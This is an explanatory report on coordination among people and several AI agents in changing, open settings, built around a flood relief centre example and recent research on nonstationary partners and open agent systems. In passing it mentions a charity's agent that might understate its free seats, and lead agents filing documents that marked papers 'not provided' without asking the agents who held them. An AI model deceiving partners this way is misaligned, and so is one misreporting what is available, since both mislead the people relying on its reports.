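# Coordinating humans and multiple AI agents in open, changing environments

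## What coordination between people and several AI agents involves

People and AI agents working in a group have to fit their actions together, much as the members of any team do. An AI agent is a system that repeatedly plans, acts through tools such as a calendar or a code repository, and observes the results, with some freedom over how it reaches its goal. Research on such groups is part of the field of multi-agent systems, which is older than today's language models. Coordinating such groups became a practical matter for many workplaces in 2026, when several companies released agents that join group chats, share task lists and message one another.

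Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, call a group of people and AI agents a mixed-agent group and describe how AI research had to change before software could take part in one. In the traditional model, a single agent acts, observes how the world has changed, revises its beliefs and decides what to do next. It treats everyone else, human or machine, as part of the world. This works badly when the others have their own plans, because they respond to what the agent does and to what they think it will do. So researchers had to give agents some representation of what others believe and intend, and a realistic model of how people decide and communicate.

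An agent acts on behalf of a person or an organisation, called its principal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model together with the program that runs it and its own documents, tools and credentials. In the paper, each agent holds its principal's instructions privately. Under this definition, two agents can run on the same model and still serve opposed interests, such as those of a buyer and a seller.

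Coordination means fitting one's actions to those of others because the outcome depends on the combination. Often several combinations would work equally well, but everyone has to settle on the same one. A convention is a combination that each person follows because the others do, such as driving on the left. Offices have many smaller, unwritten conventions, and agents miss them. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that Google placed in more than 20 of its own teams for five months. In one case, which Mollick (2026) retells in *The Organizational AI Gap*, someone casually asked how a poster was coming along, and the agent replied with a link to the draft, although the person making it wasn't ready to show it to the others. A human colleague would probably have known to say only that the poster was nearly done.

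### A flood relief centre

Suppose a county opens a relief centre in a sports hall after a river floods. A human dispatcher decides which requests the trucks answer and in what order, and a human medic looks after the injured and the chronically ill. An AI routing agent plans the trucks' journeys from road reports, and an AI supplies agent tracks the stock of food, water and medicine and reserves loads. The county is the principal of both agents. On day one the priority is food. By evening the four have a few conventions. For instance, the medic marks urgent requests in red, and the supplies agent holds a load until the dispatcher confirms it.

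On day two, a charity's agent joins. It manages the charity's vans and boats and takes instructions from the charity. The road over the east bridge closes. The water is still rising, so the priority changes from food to evacuation.

### Three coordination problems

Day one already contains a problem, even though everybody wants the same thing. A patient in a school across the river needs insulin, and only the medic knows it. The supplies agent has the record of where the insulin is, and the routing agent has the list of passable roads. If those three facts never meet, the insulin stays in the hall. This is the problem of common goals with different information. Shekkizhar and colleagues built many of their test cases this way. In their legal scenarios a lead agent must compile a document from papers that two to four specialist agents hold. The lead agents often contacted nobody, and what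 best predicted contact was whether the task's wording pointed to the missing papers. (These runs contained no people.)

The charity's agent brings a different problem. Its principal wants the boats to go first to families registered with the charity, the county wants to empty a care home, and there is one usable landing place. Both goals are reasonable, but they compete for a shared resource, and exchanging facts will not resolve the conflict. The charity's agent may even have a reason to understate how many seats it has free. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies this case with simulated users. Each user has a separate goal, the group has no built-in common goal, and all of them draw on one resource, such as an overnight computing budget or a clinic's full calendar. The paper starts from the premise that agents can each act sensibly for their own user and still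 produce a poor result for the group. In all four of its test environments, separate agents produced worse group outcomes than a single agent serving everyone.

Agents can have different goals without being hostile to one another. Shekkizhar and colleagues classify interests as cooperative, mixed-motive (partly aligned) or competitive, and much of ordinary life is mixed-motive. Gal and Grosz give the example of a driverless car, which isn't on a team with the pedestrians and drivers around it and doesn't share their destinations, but has to coordinate with them to avoid a crash. Norms, which are rules or expectations about what members of a group must, may or must not do, help with this kind of coordination.

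Participants may also be uncertain about who else is taking part. When the charity's agent sends its first message, the dispatcher does not know what it can do, whom it answers to or whether it will still be there tomorrow. Gal and Grosz contrast closed worlds, which a designer can specify in advance, with open ones, where an agent has only partial information about the others and much less control. In disaster response, they write, picking the best member for a task is harder because less information about people's abilities is directly available, and keeping volunteers engaged becomes a task in itself. A group is an open system if its agents, tasks or abilities can change while it is running.

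These problems have different remedies, though they can look identical from outside because each may result in a truck that never arrives. Pooling what the members know would fix the insulin delivery. The members need to bargain over the landing place, or have someone with the authority allot it. With an unknown newcomer, the group must first find out whom it is dealing with, because until then it can't trust the newcomer's facts or hold the newcomer to a bargain.

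### What day two demands

For each change on day two, someone must notice it, the right members must hear about it, the group must decide how to respond, and someone with the authority must approve the response.

| Change | What someone must notice | What members must share | What the group must decide | Who may authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's agent joins | A new party is acting, and for whom | Its vehicles and limits; the centre's conventions | Which tasks it takes on | The charity for its own vehicles; the county for access to stock and patient lists |
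| The bridge road closes | A road report, or a driver who has had to turn back | The closure, and which loads and patients depended on that road | Whether to detour, use boats or wait | The routing agent for a detour; the dispatcher for dropping a delivery |
| Evacuation replaces food | Water is reaching occupied streets | The new priority, to every member including the newcomer | Who leaves first, and what happens to food already on the road | The dispatcher, if the county has granted that power; the charity for its own fleet |

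Any of these steps can succeed while the next one fails. Suppose the routing agent detects the closure within seconds and sends the trucks on a longer route, but tells nobody. The supplies agent keeps loading trucks based on the old journey times, and the medic promises the school its insulin by noon. The plan fails even though each member acts correctly on the information it has.

They have lost common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that members hold and take one another to hold. Both parts of that definition matter. Even if the medic hears about the bridge on the radio, she will still interrupt the dispatcher to ask about it unless she can tell that the routing agent knows too. People maintain common ground through small exchanges, such as repeating an address back, which researchers call grounding. Changes in the world weaken common ground because some of what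 the members take for granted becomes false, and they do not all find out at the same time. Agents have a further weakness because, according to Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), they build their understanding entirely from text that the team makes searchable, so they miss remarks made in the corridor. Messaging alone does not solve the problem either. Shekkizhar and colleagues found lead agents filing finished documents that listed papers as "not provided" when other agents, whom the lead had never contacted, had them.

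Meta-level governance means the arrangements that decide who may change the group's goals, roles and rules, and how. An agent's right to choose detours within the plan does not include the right to put evacuation before food, because that changes the plan's purpose. Changing conditions put pressure on these arrangements because the group usually made them with other circumstances in mind. The official who could approve the change may be out of reach, and the charity never agreed to take the county's orders. It can also be unclear who has authority over a single agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent usually has several principals, among them its developer, the organisation that deploys it and the person using it, and that deciding whose interests come first is partly a question of governance. On a smaller scale, Mollick says the AI on his own team takes orders from everyone,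 and he complains that models in general, when they need something, go back to whoever started the task instead of to the right person. At the relief centre, a model that did this would ask the volunteer who typed in a food request whether the county may cancel it.

### One assistant, many agents, many people

How much coordination a group needs depends on how many people and agents it has. One person and one assistant need little, because the person gives all the instructions and sees all the answers, though the two can still misunderstand each other. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) put Slackbot, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack, in this category, as a private helper for an individual user.

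One person working with many agents still settles most questions of authority alone. The difficulty is sharing information, since the agents may not be able to see one another's work. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026), Oskar Groth, who runs a software company with no other staff, describes how he at first copied bug reports by hand from one agent's conversation to another's and tried to remember which agent was changing which part of the code. He then put an orchestrating agent in charge of each area of work. In two weeks in the autumn, his code repositories received 5,001 commits (saved sets of changes). That count measures activity rather than the value of the result, and he still calls himself the bottleneck, but his account leaves little doubt that people work this way.

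Makers of coding tools now sell or test this arrangement. Anthropic's *Projects redesigned* (2026) describes a lead agent that divides a job among parallel sessions, each working on its own copy of the code, with a shared memory that they all read and add to. Anthropic brought these projects to its business plans as a beta on 30 November, though KIberblick's *Claude Projects* (2026) notes that each project still belongs to one person. A related feature, documented in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, gives a lead and its fellow agents mailboxes and a shared task list. The software locks the list while an agent claims a task so that two agents can't take the same one. This feature is still experimental and off by default.

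When many people each have agents, all three coordination problems can occur at once. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a workspace for this arrangement in beta on 10 November 2026. In *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*, Khandelwal writes that each teammate directs a personal lead agent, the lead agents talk to one another, and a shared board lists who is doing what. If an engineer is adding reviews to a product page that a designer is redesigning, their lead agents are meant to spot the overlap and agree on how to proceed. Several of Cursor's own teams use the workspace to hand over on-call duty, and in one handover the incoming engineer's agent already had the list of open incidents. This account is good evidence that such groups exist, but it comes from the product's maker and includes no measurements, so it is weak evidence of how well they work.

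Paliskara and colleagues supply two terms for the ways in which agents can serve several people. In a peer-to-peer team each user has a separate agent and the agents can message one another, which is roughly Cursor's design. A coordinator is a single agent that serves every user and sees every request. (Cursor and Anthropic also use the word "coordinator" for an agent that directs one person's other agents; here that is a lead agent.)

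Some products come close to the single shared agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that joins a Slack channel and takes requests from anyone in it, while administrators set its access and spending limits. Anthropic reports that an internal version creates 65% of its product team's code. Some Anthropic teams also keep a written roster of people and agents, listing what each one owns. People set the overall goal and choose which agents may propose new work, which is a simple form of meta-level governance.

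The Google study is the best evidence that doesn't come from product announcements. Over the five months, its agent produced more than 11,000 responses, and Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. The interviewers worked for Google but had no part in designing the agent. They studied how teams reacted to it and did not test whether it improved the work.

Groups with several people and several agents are not yet the norm. On 30 November 2026, Mollick still called AI a "single-player technology", built for one person who works with one AI or directs many agents. He argues that if 10,000 people at a company each have a powerful AI, the company simply has 10,000 private accounts.

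## Why coordination breaks when the others keep changing

Most methods for teaching software to act also assume a single player. They model the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) identify the key assumption as stationarity, meaning that the probabilities and rewards do not change over time. Experience is then a reliable guide, because an action that usually worked in a given situation will keep working equally often. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each state. Under suitable settings, these estimates provably converge on the right values if the agent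 tries every action in every state often enough, but the proof assumes a stationary world.

### What one member of a group faces

In a group, the next state depends on what everyone does. Write s for the present state, s′ for the next one, aᵢ for the action of member i and a₋ᵢ for the combined actions of all the others. The world fixes P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), the chance of reaching s′ once everybody has acted. But member i controls only aᵢ. The others act according to their policies, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability that they take a particular combination of actions in state s. To find what its own action is likely to lead to, member i has to average over everything the others might do, weighting each combination by its probability. *Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) gives the result in one line, where the sum runs over all the combinations a₋ᵢ:

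Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

Whenever the others learn, their policies, π₋ᵢ, change, and Pᵢ usually changes with them, even if the physical world, P, and member i's own behavior stay the same. Member i is then in a nonstationary environment, where the same action in the same situation no longer has the same likely results, and Q-learning loses its guarantee. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that the expected reward of an agent with a fixed policy in a fixed world can still change because the others have updated their policies.

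Suppose the flood relief centre has two depots, A and B. In each round, the dispatcher sends the loading crew to one depot and the routing agent sends the trucks to one, neither knowing the other's choice. A delivery succeeds only if they pick the same depot, so if the routing agent picks A, its chance of success is the probability that the dispatcher picks A. For 100 rounds, that probability is 90%. Then the dispatcher's habits change, and sending the trucks to A works only 20% of the time, even though the roads and depots are the same.

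Suppose the routing agent sees the dispatcher's choice after each round and goes wherever the dispatcher has gone more often. If it averages its whole history, after n further rounds it will have seen about 90 + 0.2n choices of A out of 100 + n. That share drops below half after about 134 further rounds, and only then does the agent switch. By then it has missed about 80 deliveries that an immediate switch would have saved. An agent that uses only the last 20 rounds switches after about 12, because its window then holds eight old rounds and twelve new ones, with an expected 9.6 choices of A. It misses about seven such deliveries.

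### Speed against false alarms

However, a short memory can mislead the routing agent. If a different dispatcher picks A with a fixed 60% probability, A is the right choice for the trucks. But in about 13% of 20-round windows, this dispatcher will pick A fewer than ten times, and the routing agent will wrongly move to B. The same calculation gives the trade-off for other memory lengths.

| Rounds remembered | Rounds needed to switch after the real change | Chance of wrongly preferring B when the dispatcher picks A 60% of the time |
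|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 32% |
| 20 | 12 | 13% |
| 100 | 58 | 2% |

The best memory length depends on how much harm each mistake does. Here a false alarm does fairly little, since going to B with the 60% dispatcher succeeds 40% of the time instead of 60%. Failing to notice the real change lowers the chance of success in each round by three times as much. If every switch meant unloading a dozen trucks, a longer memory would be better.

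Coordination gets harder if the dispatcher is also adapting to the routing agent. Suppose an unlucky run leads the routing agent to switch to B. The dispatcher sees trucks at B and starts to favour B as well, so the routing agent's mistaken reading comes true. Or both might switch at once and miss each other again. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this kind of nonstationarity comes from the structured learning of the other agents and can't be treated as random noise. Collecting more data would average out noise, but here the data describe partner behaviour that has since changed.

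*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) measured the trade-off with two learning agents and no people. One agent sees the colour of a goal and sends a message, and the other reads the message and moves, so the pair have to invent a code by trial and error. Halfway through 40,000 practice episodes, the researchers changed either the colours or the rewarded target. A detector monitored only the pair's scores. With smoothed scores, it raised its first alarm an average of 52 episodes after the colour change and 104 after the target change. But it had already raised about 300 false alarms before each change, or roughly one every 67 episodes, so chance alone would produce an alarm about that soon.

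The paper's own method adds a step that brings out sudden movements in the smoothed scores. It took about 250 to 260 episodes to detect the change, with only 8 to 11 false alarms beforehand. This is nominally slower, but the few false alarms make it much more likely that the detector was responding to the change. With raw scores, the detector missed the change in four of six runs. Each condition had only three runs, and the delays varied a lot. The colour change also had little immediate effect on average scores, so a group that watches only its results may find out late that a convention has broken.

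### Five ways to deal with a changing partner

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning methods into five responses to this problem, in order of sophistication. They call any other agent an "opponent", friendly or not.

The simplest response is to ignore the problem and treat the partner as if its strategy never changes. The routing agent that averages its whole history does this, using a method called fictitious play. This approach can work with very little information, since a Q-learning agent needs to see only its own rewards. It fails when the partner changes strategy after the agent has settled on an answer. However, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that agents that ignore one another can perform satisfactorily in practice, even though in theory they may never converge.

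Forgetting means giving more weight to recent rounds, with a window or with a discount on older observations. It assumes that the recent past is a good guide to the near future. A well-known method called "win or learn fast" learns quickly when it is losing and cautiously when it is winning. It was designed to settle down when it plays against a copy of itself, and that guarantee doesn't hold with a different kind of partner. Forgetting also doesn't help an agent learn about options it has stopped trying. A routing agent that gave up on a depot because its gate was flooded won't discover that the gate has reopened unless it sends a truck there now and then. Some methods therefore revisit neglected options on purpose, even though some of those trips will be wasted.

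An agent can react much faster if it knows in advance which behaviours to expect. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this responding to target opponents. Suppose the routing agent knows that the dispatcher has a dry-weather mode (A 90% of the time) and a flood mode (A 20% of the time). One choice of B is eight times as likely in flood mode, and two in a row are 64 times as likely, so the agent may need only a few rounds to recognise a change. But this approach depends on having a complete list of behaviours. A new dispatcher who picks A 60% of the time fits neither mode, and the agent will tend to switch back and forth between two wrong descriptions.

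Other methods learn a model of the partner from scratch. In one of them, the agent first acts at random to see how the partner responds, then builds a model and works out the best reply. It keeps building a second model from newer rounds, and if the two differ by more than a set threshold, it concludes that the partner has changed and starts again. Some methods also store old models so that the agent can recognise a partner who returns to an earlier strategy. These methods all assume that the partner stays the same for long enough to be modelled. If everyone is always updating, the history mixes observations of what are in effect several different partners, a problem Lin and colleagues call policy drift.

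These models also leave out the possibility that the partner is modelling the agent. Theory of mind, the last of the five, accounts for this. A level-zero player follows a fixed rule, a level-one player chooses the best reply to level zero, and each higher level replies to a mixture of the levels below it. Someone has to specify the level-zero rules in advance, and the computation required rises steeply. In one formal version, an agent that considers 10 models of its partner at each of three levels has to solve on the order of 1,000 planning problems.

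More reasoning doesn't always help. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes two language-model agents that each reason one step about the other and remember only the last round. After they fail to coordinate, each expects the other to switch, so both stay where they are and fail again. Other pairs kept swapping places at the same time. Agents did best when their depth of reasoning suited their partner's, so an agent also has to find out how deeply its partner reasons, even though the partner may be changing.

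### Knowing about a change and acting on it

These five responses rely on inferring a change from behaviour. In the survey's introductory example, a predator and its prey cannot communicate. Members of a working group usually can, so the dispatcher could save the routing agent its 12 rounds by announcing "from now on, depot B", provided the agent then changes what it does.

In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents often continue with an outdated plan even after correctly working out that a partner is doing something new. They used artificial partners in cooperative games such as Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen. They define the belief-action gap as the share of decisions in which an agent correctly identifies its partner's current task but still chooses or continues a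 task that doesn't fit with it. For example, an agent might know that its partner has started fetching plates but keep walking to the plates itself.

An agent can close the gap by replanning constantly, but then it keeps dropping its work. Goel and colleagues' agent predicts what its partner would do if its current estimate were right, and compares that with what the partner does. It interrupts itself only if the partner's actions are very unlikely under an estimate that had been stable and high-confidence, and it hasn't interrupted itself too recently. Agents with simpler triggers could score about as well, but they replanned more than 100 times per game, far more often than the selective agent. This is the same trade-off as in the depot example, and here a false alarm interrupts the agent's work.

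Language models may also respond less to new evidence as an interaction goes on. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B played repeated games against an opponent of unknown type. Early on, it revised its internal estimate of the opponent by about as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, prescribes. Later, it revised the estimate too little. The model dates from 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. Updating too little is still a concern for long shared projects, because an agent that does so late in a project behaves rather like the one that averages its whole history.

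People seem better at this than language models, at least in one comparison. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared human and language-model groups in a series of games where members had to adjust to unseen partners using only feedback given to the whole group. The human groups reliably improved from game to game, while the language-model groups mostly stayed level over ten games, and some got worse.

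### Where the change comes from

The equation separates changes in the world from changes in the other members. When the east bridge closes, P changes: the same set of actions by everyone now leads somewhere else. A road report can confirm it, and one message can tell the whole group. Changes in π₋ᵢ are harder to confirm because nobody can look up another member's policy. They can come from people who adapt, from agents that learn, or from agents that somebody has altered. (Members can also join or leave, which changes the equation's list of actors.)

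People adapt to the agents they work with. A dispatcher who has seen the routing agent choose well for a week may stop checking its routes, which leaves an agent that learned to rely on those checks without them. Agents also learn about the people they work with. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which the agent learns from the person's responses, which its own earlier outputs have shaped. If the agent only offers the dispatcher motorway routes, it may conclude from the approvals that the dispatcher prefers motorways.

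When agents learn alongside one another, each one's learning makes it less predictable to the rest. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that this can destroy cooperation that benefits everyone. Suppose two boats can rescue four families only by working together, while a boat working alone can safely rescue three other people. If the joint rescue is worth 4 to each boat and the solo rescue is worth 3, joining in is worthwhile only if the partner turns up more than 75% of the time. If experiments and half-learned habits push a partner's reliability below that threshold, the other boat does better alone, which makes the joint rescue even less reliable. The paper finds that this collapse is irreversible under standard learning rules, and proposes that an agent adjust its learning according to how unpredictable its partner currently is.

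The last source of change is specific to software. A language-model agent may behave differently tomorrow because its developer has updated the model, new material has been added to its memory, or someone has given it another tool. Lou and colleagues include this in a wider account of why agents are hard to predict, in which they distinguish three kinds of uncertainty.

Trajectory uncertainty is about what an agent will do during a task. The agent chooses steps, delegates and replans as results come in, so nobody can know everything it will do until it has finished. The dispatcher who asks for insulin to reach the school by noon doesn't know whether the routing agent will divert a food truck to deliver it. Epistemic uncertainty is about what the agent produces, and it applies to every output even if the agent never changes. A fluent report that the school road is passable may be based on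 this morning's survey or on very little evidence, and the wording may not show which.

Regime uncertainty is uncertainty about the abilities, constraints and objectives that govern an agent. These can change between one task and the next, and users may not know. If the routing agent's developer updates the model overnight, the agent keeps the same name and chat window, but the dispatcher's 100 rounds of experience were all with the old version. More rounds with that version would not have helped the dispatcher anticipate the change.

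Lou and colleagues use this to challenge the common assumption that team members who keep comparing notes and correcting one another will understand each other better over time. Corrections can become outdated, which they call corrective obsolescence. Suppose the dispatcher notices the routing agent sending heavy trucks over a weak bridge and tells it to keep them off bridges altogether. A later version of the agent checks weight limits properly, but the old instruction is still in its memory, so it keeps heavy trucks off the one bridge that is safe.

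The article is a conceptual commentary with no data, and it covers only one person and one agent. The problem should be worse in a larger group, since several agents could change on different days and each would have to relearn how the others behave.

### A simulated town under changing demand

A simulated town provides some evidence on how much the underlying model matters. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents on a map of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and talked, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The town had 762 registered places, most with priced menus. The software accounted for every rupee, so the researchers could trace how money moved. They analysed 91 runs, most covering two simulated weeks, with no human participants.

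The main test was whether the town would respond to a change in demand. With 12 times as many tourists arriving, business revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each took in about three times as much. Total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that chance could easily produce, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners repriced about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items, whether the town was quiet or full.

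Regmi and colleagues call this a demand shock, but the comparison is between separate runs with a constant low or high arrival rate. The wage and price figures from those runs show that the agents' policies hardly depended on demand. Another condition had the number of tourists jump about 14-fold partway through and then fall back, but the figures don't come from it, so they don't show how quickly agents notice a sudden change. This is a different failure from the moving partner in the depot example. Staff and competitors learn that a restaurant is busy through its wages and prices, so if owners never change them, nobody else has anything to respond to.

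Agents also held on to money given directly to them. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents, who still had about 97% of it 311 simulated hours later. Human households typically spend between 20% and 50% of a windfall. The agents were poor at learning from failed actions, too. More than 94% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limits how many conversations an agent can be in. The limit was a design choice, but the agents received the same plain error message thousands of times with no measurable shift away from the invitation tool.

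Replacing the model Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers measured. Median wealth fell by 23%, and failures of economic actions more than doubled. Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on the economic outcomes, but six matched pairs of runs may have been too few to detect a moderate effect. The model swap is only indirect evidence about regime uncertainty. The agents behaved differently despite having the same town, tools and roles, but the researchers swapped models between runs, never during one, and the replacement needed different technical settings to work properly.

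The town also looked more stable over shorter periods. After two weeks, the agents' ranking by wealth was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96, so anyone who stopped watching then would have concluded that it was fixed. The correlation was 0.83 after 12 weeks, and 0.75 after 26 weeks in the only run that lasted that long.

The results come from one town and two fairly small models, and the starting menus made prices sticky by design. Other simulated economies have responded more. In *SimCity* (2025), prices moved after a shock and gradually returned to their old level. *EconAI* (2026) added news of the March 2020 Covid-19 emergency to every agent's prompt, and households began saving more while unemployment rose sharply. These systems differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but *EconAI* told every agent that conditions had changed, whereas the town's agents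 had to notice the tourists for themselves. Regmi and colleagues suggest testing whether the money starts to reach workers if business owners are reminded that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but they have not yet run this test.

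## When agents, tasks and abilities come and go

In the depot example, the dispatcher and the routing agent changed their habits, but there were always two of them and two depots. Real groups gain and lose members as they work. *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms from earlier research for what can change while a system runs. Agent openness means that agents join or leave, and task openness means that tasks appear or disappear. Frame openness means that a member stays but its goals, preferences or abilities change.

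At the relief centre, agent openness occurs when the charity's agent arrives or a driver goes home at midnight. A call to evacuate the care home adds a task, and if a helicopter flies the insulin patient to hospital, the delivery to the school is no longer needed. Frame openness is harder to see because the lists of members and jobs stay the same. One of the charity's boats may develop engine trouble and carry only half its usual load, or the charity may tell its agent to put the care home ahead of registered families. One kind of openness can also cause another. When a truck breaks down, for example, towing it becomes a new task.

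### Why a policy for a fixed team fails

Ordinary randomness is easier to handle because a designer can list the possibilities in advance. If the bridge road has a 10% chance of flooding each hour, the routing agent can plan around that chance, and it already has a way to represent a flooded road. The last section's equation also relies on fixed lists of members and their actions.

If each member can choose among six actions, four members have 6⁴ = 1,296 joint actions and five have 7,776. A table of values learned for the group of four has no entries for the joint actions of the group of five. Most neural networks have a similar problem, because they take a fixed number of inputs. A network trained with three vehicles has no input for the position of a fourth. Its outputs also have fixed meanings. If output 4 means "deliver to the school", it is useless once the school is empty, and no output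 means "deliver to the care home". Designers can add spare slots and block the unused ones, which is called padding, but a network with ten slots still can't accept an eleventh vehicle.

Newcomers can also change what a role involves. Suppose the routing agent has learned to pass every river crossing to the dispatcher, because only the dispatcher could call in a boat. That habit becomes wasteful when the charity's boats arrive, even though neither the dispatcher nor the routing agent has changed. In *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue that the conventions robots develop by training together become liabilities when they have to work with unfamiliar partners.

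Both papers change the mathematics so that the list of members can vary. Li and colleagues define a joint action as a set of any number of pairs, each made up of a member and its action. Their transition rule gives probabilities for the next state and for which members will be present next. Saleh Abadi and colleagues rebuild the game at every step from the current tasks and agents, so if a new fire breaks out, every agent gains the option of fighting it.

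Openness can also limit how closely a group agrees. *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond* (Monnoyer de Galland, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each hold a number, such as an estimate of the water level. Agents meet in random pairs, and both adopt the average of their two numbers. A closed group eventually reaches agreement this way, but a group whose members keep being replaced never does. With four agents and one replacement for every nine exchanges, the paper's formulas imply that disagreement, measured as the variance of the numbers, averages about 11% of its starting level in the long run. With as many replacements as exchanges, the figure is about 53%. When members leave, the group can also lose information it still needs, and it may have to clear out old information they left behind.

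### How much work a newcomer causes

Jamroga, Męski and Szreter (2013), in *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems*, propose measuring a system's degree of openness to a new agent as the fewest changes needed to make a formal model of the system work properly again after the agent is added. Zero means that the system is fully open to that agent. The same measure works for removing an agent.

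In the main example, cryptographers at dinner want to know whether one of them or their employer is paying, without learning which cryptographer it is if one of them is. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Everyone then announces whether the two coins they can see match or differ, and a cryptographer who is paying says the opposite of the truth. Because two people see each coin, the number of "differ" announcements is even if everyone tells the truth, so an odd number means one of the cryptographers is paying.

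Adding one diner to a table of n takes 10n + 54 changes to the model if each diner has a private channel to every other diner. Ten of these changes relink the neighbours, each existing diner needs ten more, and 44 are to the parts that choose the payer and count the announcements. That is 154 changes for a table of ten and 1,054 for a table of a hundred. If everyone announces to the whole table instead, adding a diner takes 54 changes, however many are already there. In a third version, diners have no fixed neighbours and find partners for themselves, so adding one requires no changes. The protocol then has to include pairing up, which takes several rounds. Jamroga and colleagues still consider the step from 54 to zero a big one, because if any changes are needed, somebody has to work out a correct procedure for adding people.

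A relief centre resembles the version with private channels if each pair of members has its own private arrangement, and is closer to announcing aloud if everyone posts requests in the same format on a shared board. How open a system is also depends on who joins. In another of the paper's examples, trains share a tunnel under one controller, and the system should accept extra trains easily but not necessarily a second controller. Likewise, the relief centre could probably add a boat easily, but adding a second dispatcher would mean rewriting many of its rules.

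### PLATO: a policy for any number of agents and tasks

PLATO, built by Saleh Abadi and colleagues, avoids fixed slots by treating agents and tasks as sets. Each agent calculates the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of the numbers that describe all the current agents. This summary is the same length for three agents as for thirty, and it doesn't depend on their order. A small neural network turns the summary into a "query". Another network turns the description of each current task into a "key", and there is one more key for doing nothing. The agent scores how well its query matches each key, converts the scores into probabilities and picks an option. If the tasks are five fires, the agent has six options, and a sixth fire adds a seventh without retraining.

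Another network, used only in training, estimates how well the group is doing. It takes a graph that connects agents to the tasks they could work on, passes information along the connections and averages the result, so it can also handle any number of agents and tasks.

The researchers tested PLATO on simulated wildfires. Firefighting agents at fixed positions had 100 steps to fight fires within range or wait. Putting out a fire of size s earned 2ˢ points, and letting it burn out lost the same number. Agents left to refill when they ran out of suppressant. The table gives average scores on a four-by-four grid.

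| Condition | PLATO | Best other learning method | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No openness | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Fires spread | 19 | 12 | 10 |
| New fires start at random; refilling is less reliable | 229 | 129 | 161 |
| Both kinds of new fire; refilling is least reliable | 149 | 74 | 81 |

PLATO has an advantage only when the system is open. In the last two conditions, a policy of always fighting the strongest fire beat every learning method except PLATO.

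Results were mixed when the researchers moved trained agents to a new grid without retraining. PLATO agents trained on a three-by-three grid did best on a five-by-five grid in every open condition. But those trained on a two-by-three grid averaged only 5 points on a three-by-three grid in the most open condition, while two methods not designed for openness scored 25 and 27. Saleh Abadi and colleagues prove that PLATO is well defined for any number of agents and tasks, which guarantees that a choice is valid but not that it is good. PLATO also assumes that agents can see all agents and tasks and that each task allows only one action. The tests did not include frame openness or people.

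Li and colleagues tested a different method on teams of robots chasing a moving target, with pursuers joining or dropping out during the chase. It beat standard methods in new surroundings, with unfamiliar partners and with different team sizes. The policies then worked on real drones and four-legged robots without further training, but all the partners were again machines.

### Replanning at each arrival

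Agents can make a new plan whenever the agents, tasks or abilities change, instead of learning a policy for every possible group. The 2026 competition of the Methods for Open Agent Systems Evaluation Initiative (MOASEI) provides a small test of this approach. Patino, Billings and colleagues (2026) report in *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* that eight teams registered but only one, DLC, submitted an entry. In a simulated ride-sharing service, DLC planned all the drivers' routes together and replanned them whenever a new passenger appeared.

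Over 213 runs, DLC completed 13.62 rides on average. The best of the organisers' greedy baselines, which take whatever looks best at the moment, completed 15.38. DLC's passengers waited slightly less for a pickup (24.1 steps against 25.5), but their rides took almost three times as long (34.9 steps against 12.1).

These figures don't show whether planning works better than learning or simple rules. No team entered a learning method in 2026, and with only one planner, we can't tell whether the results come from planning in general or from this team's choices. The organisers also hadn't said how much a completed ride counted against waiting and riding time, so DLC may have been aiming for a different balance from the greedy baseline. Patino and colleagues themselves say that the event supports no broad conclusions about methods.

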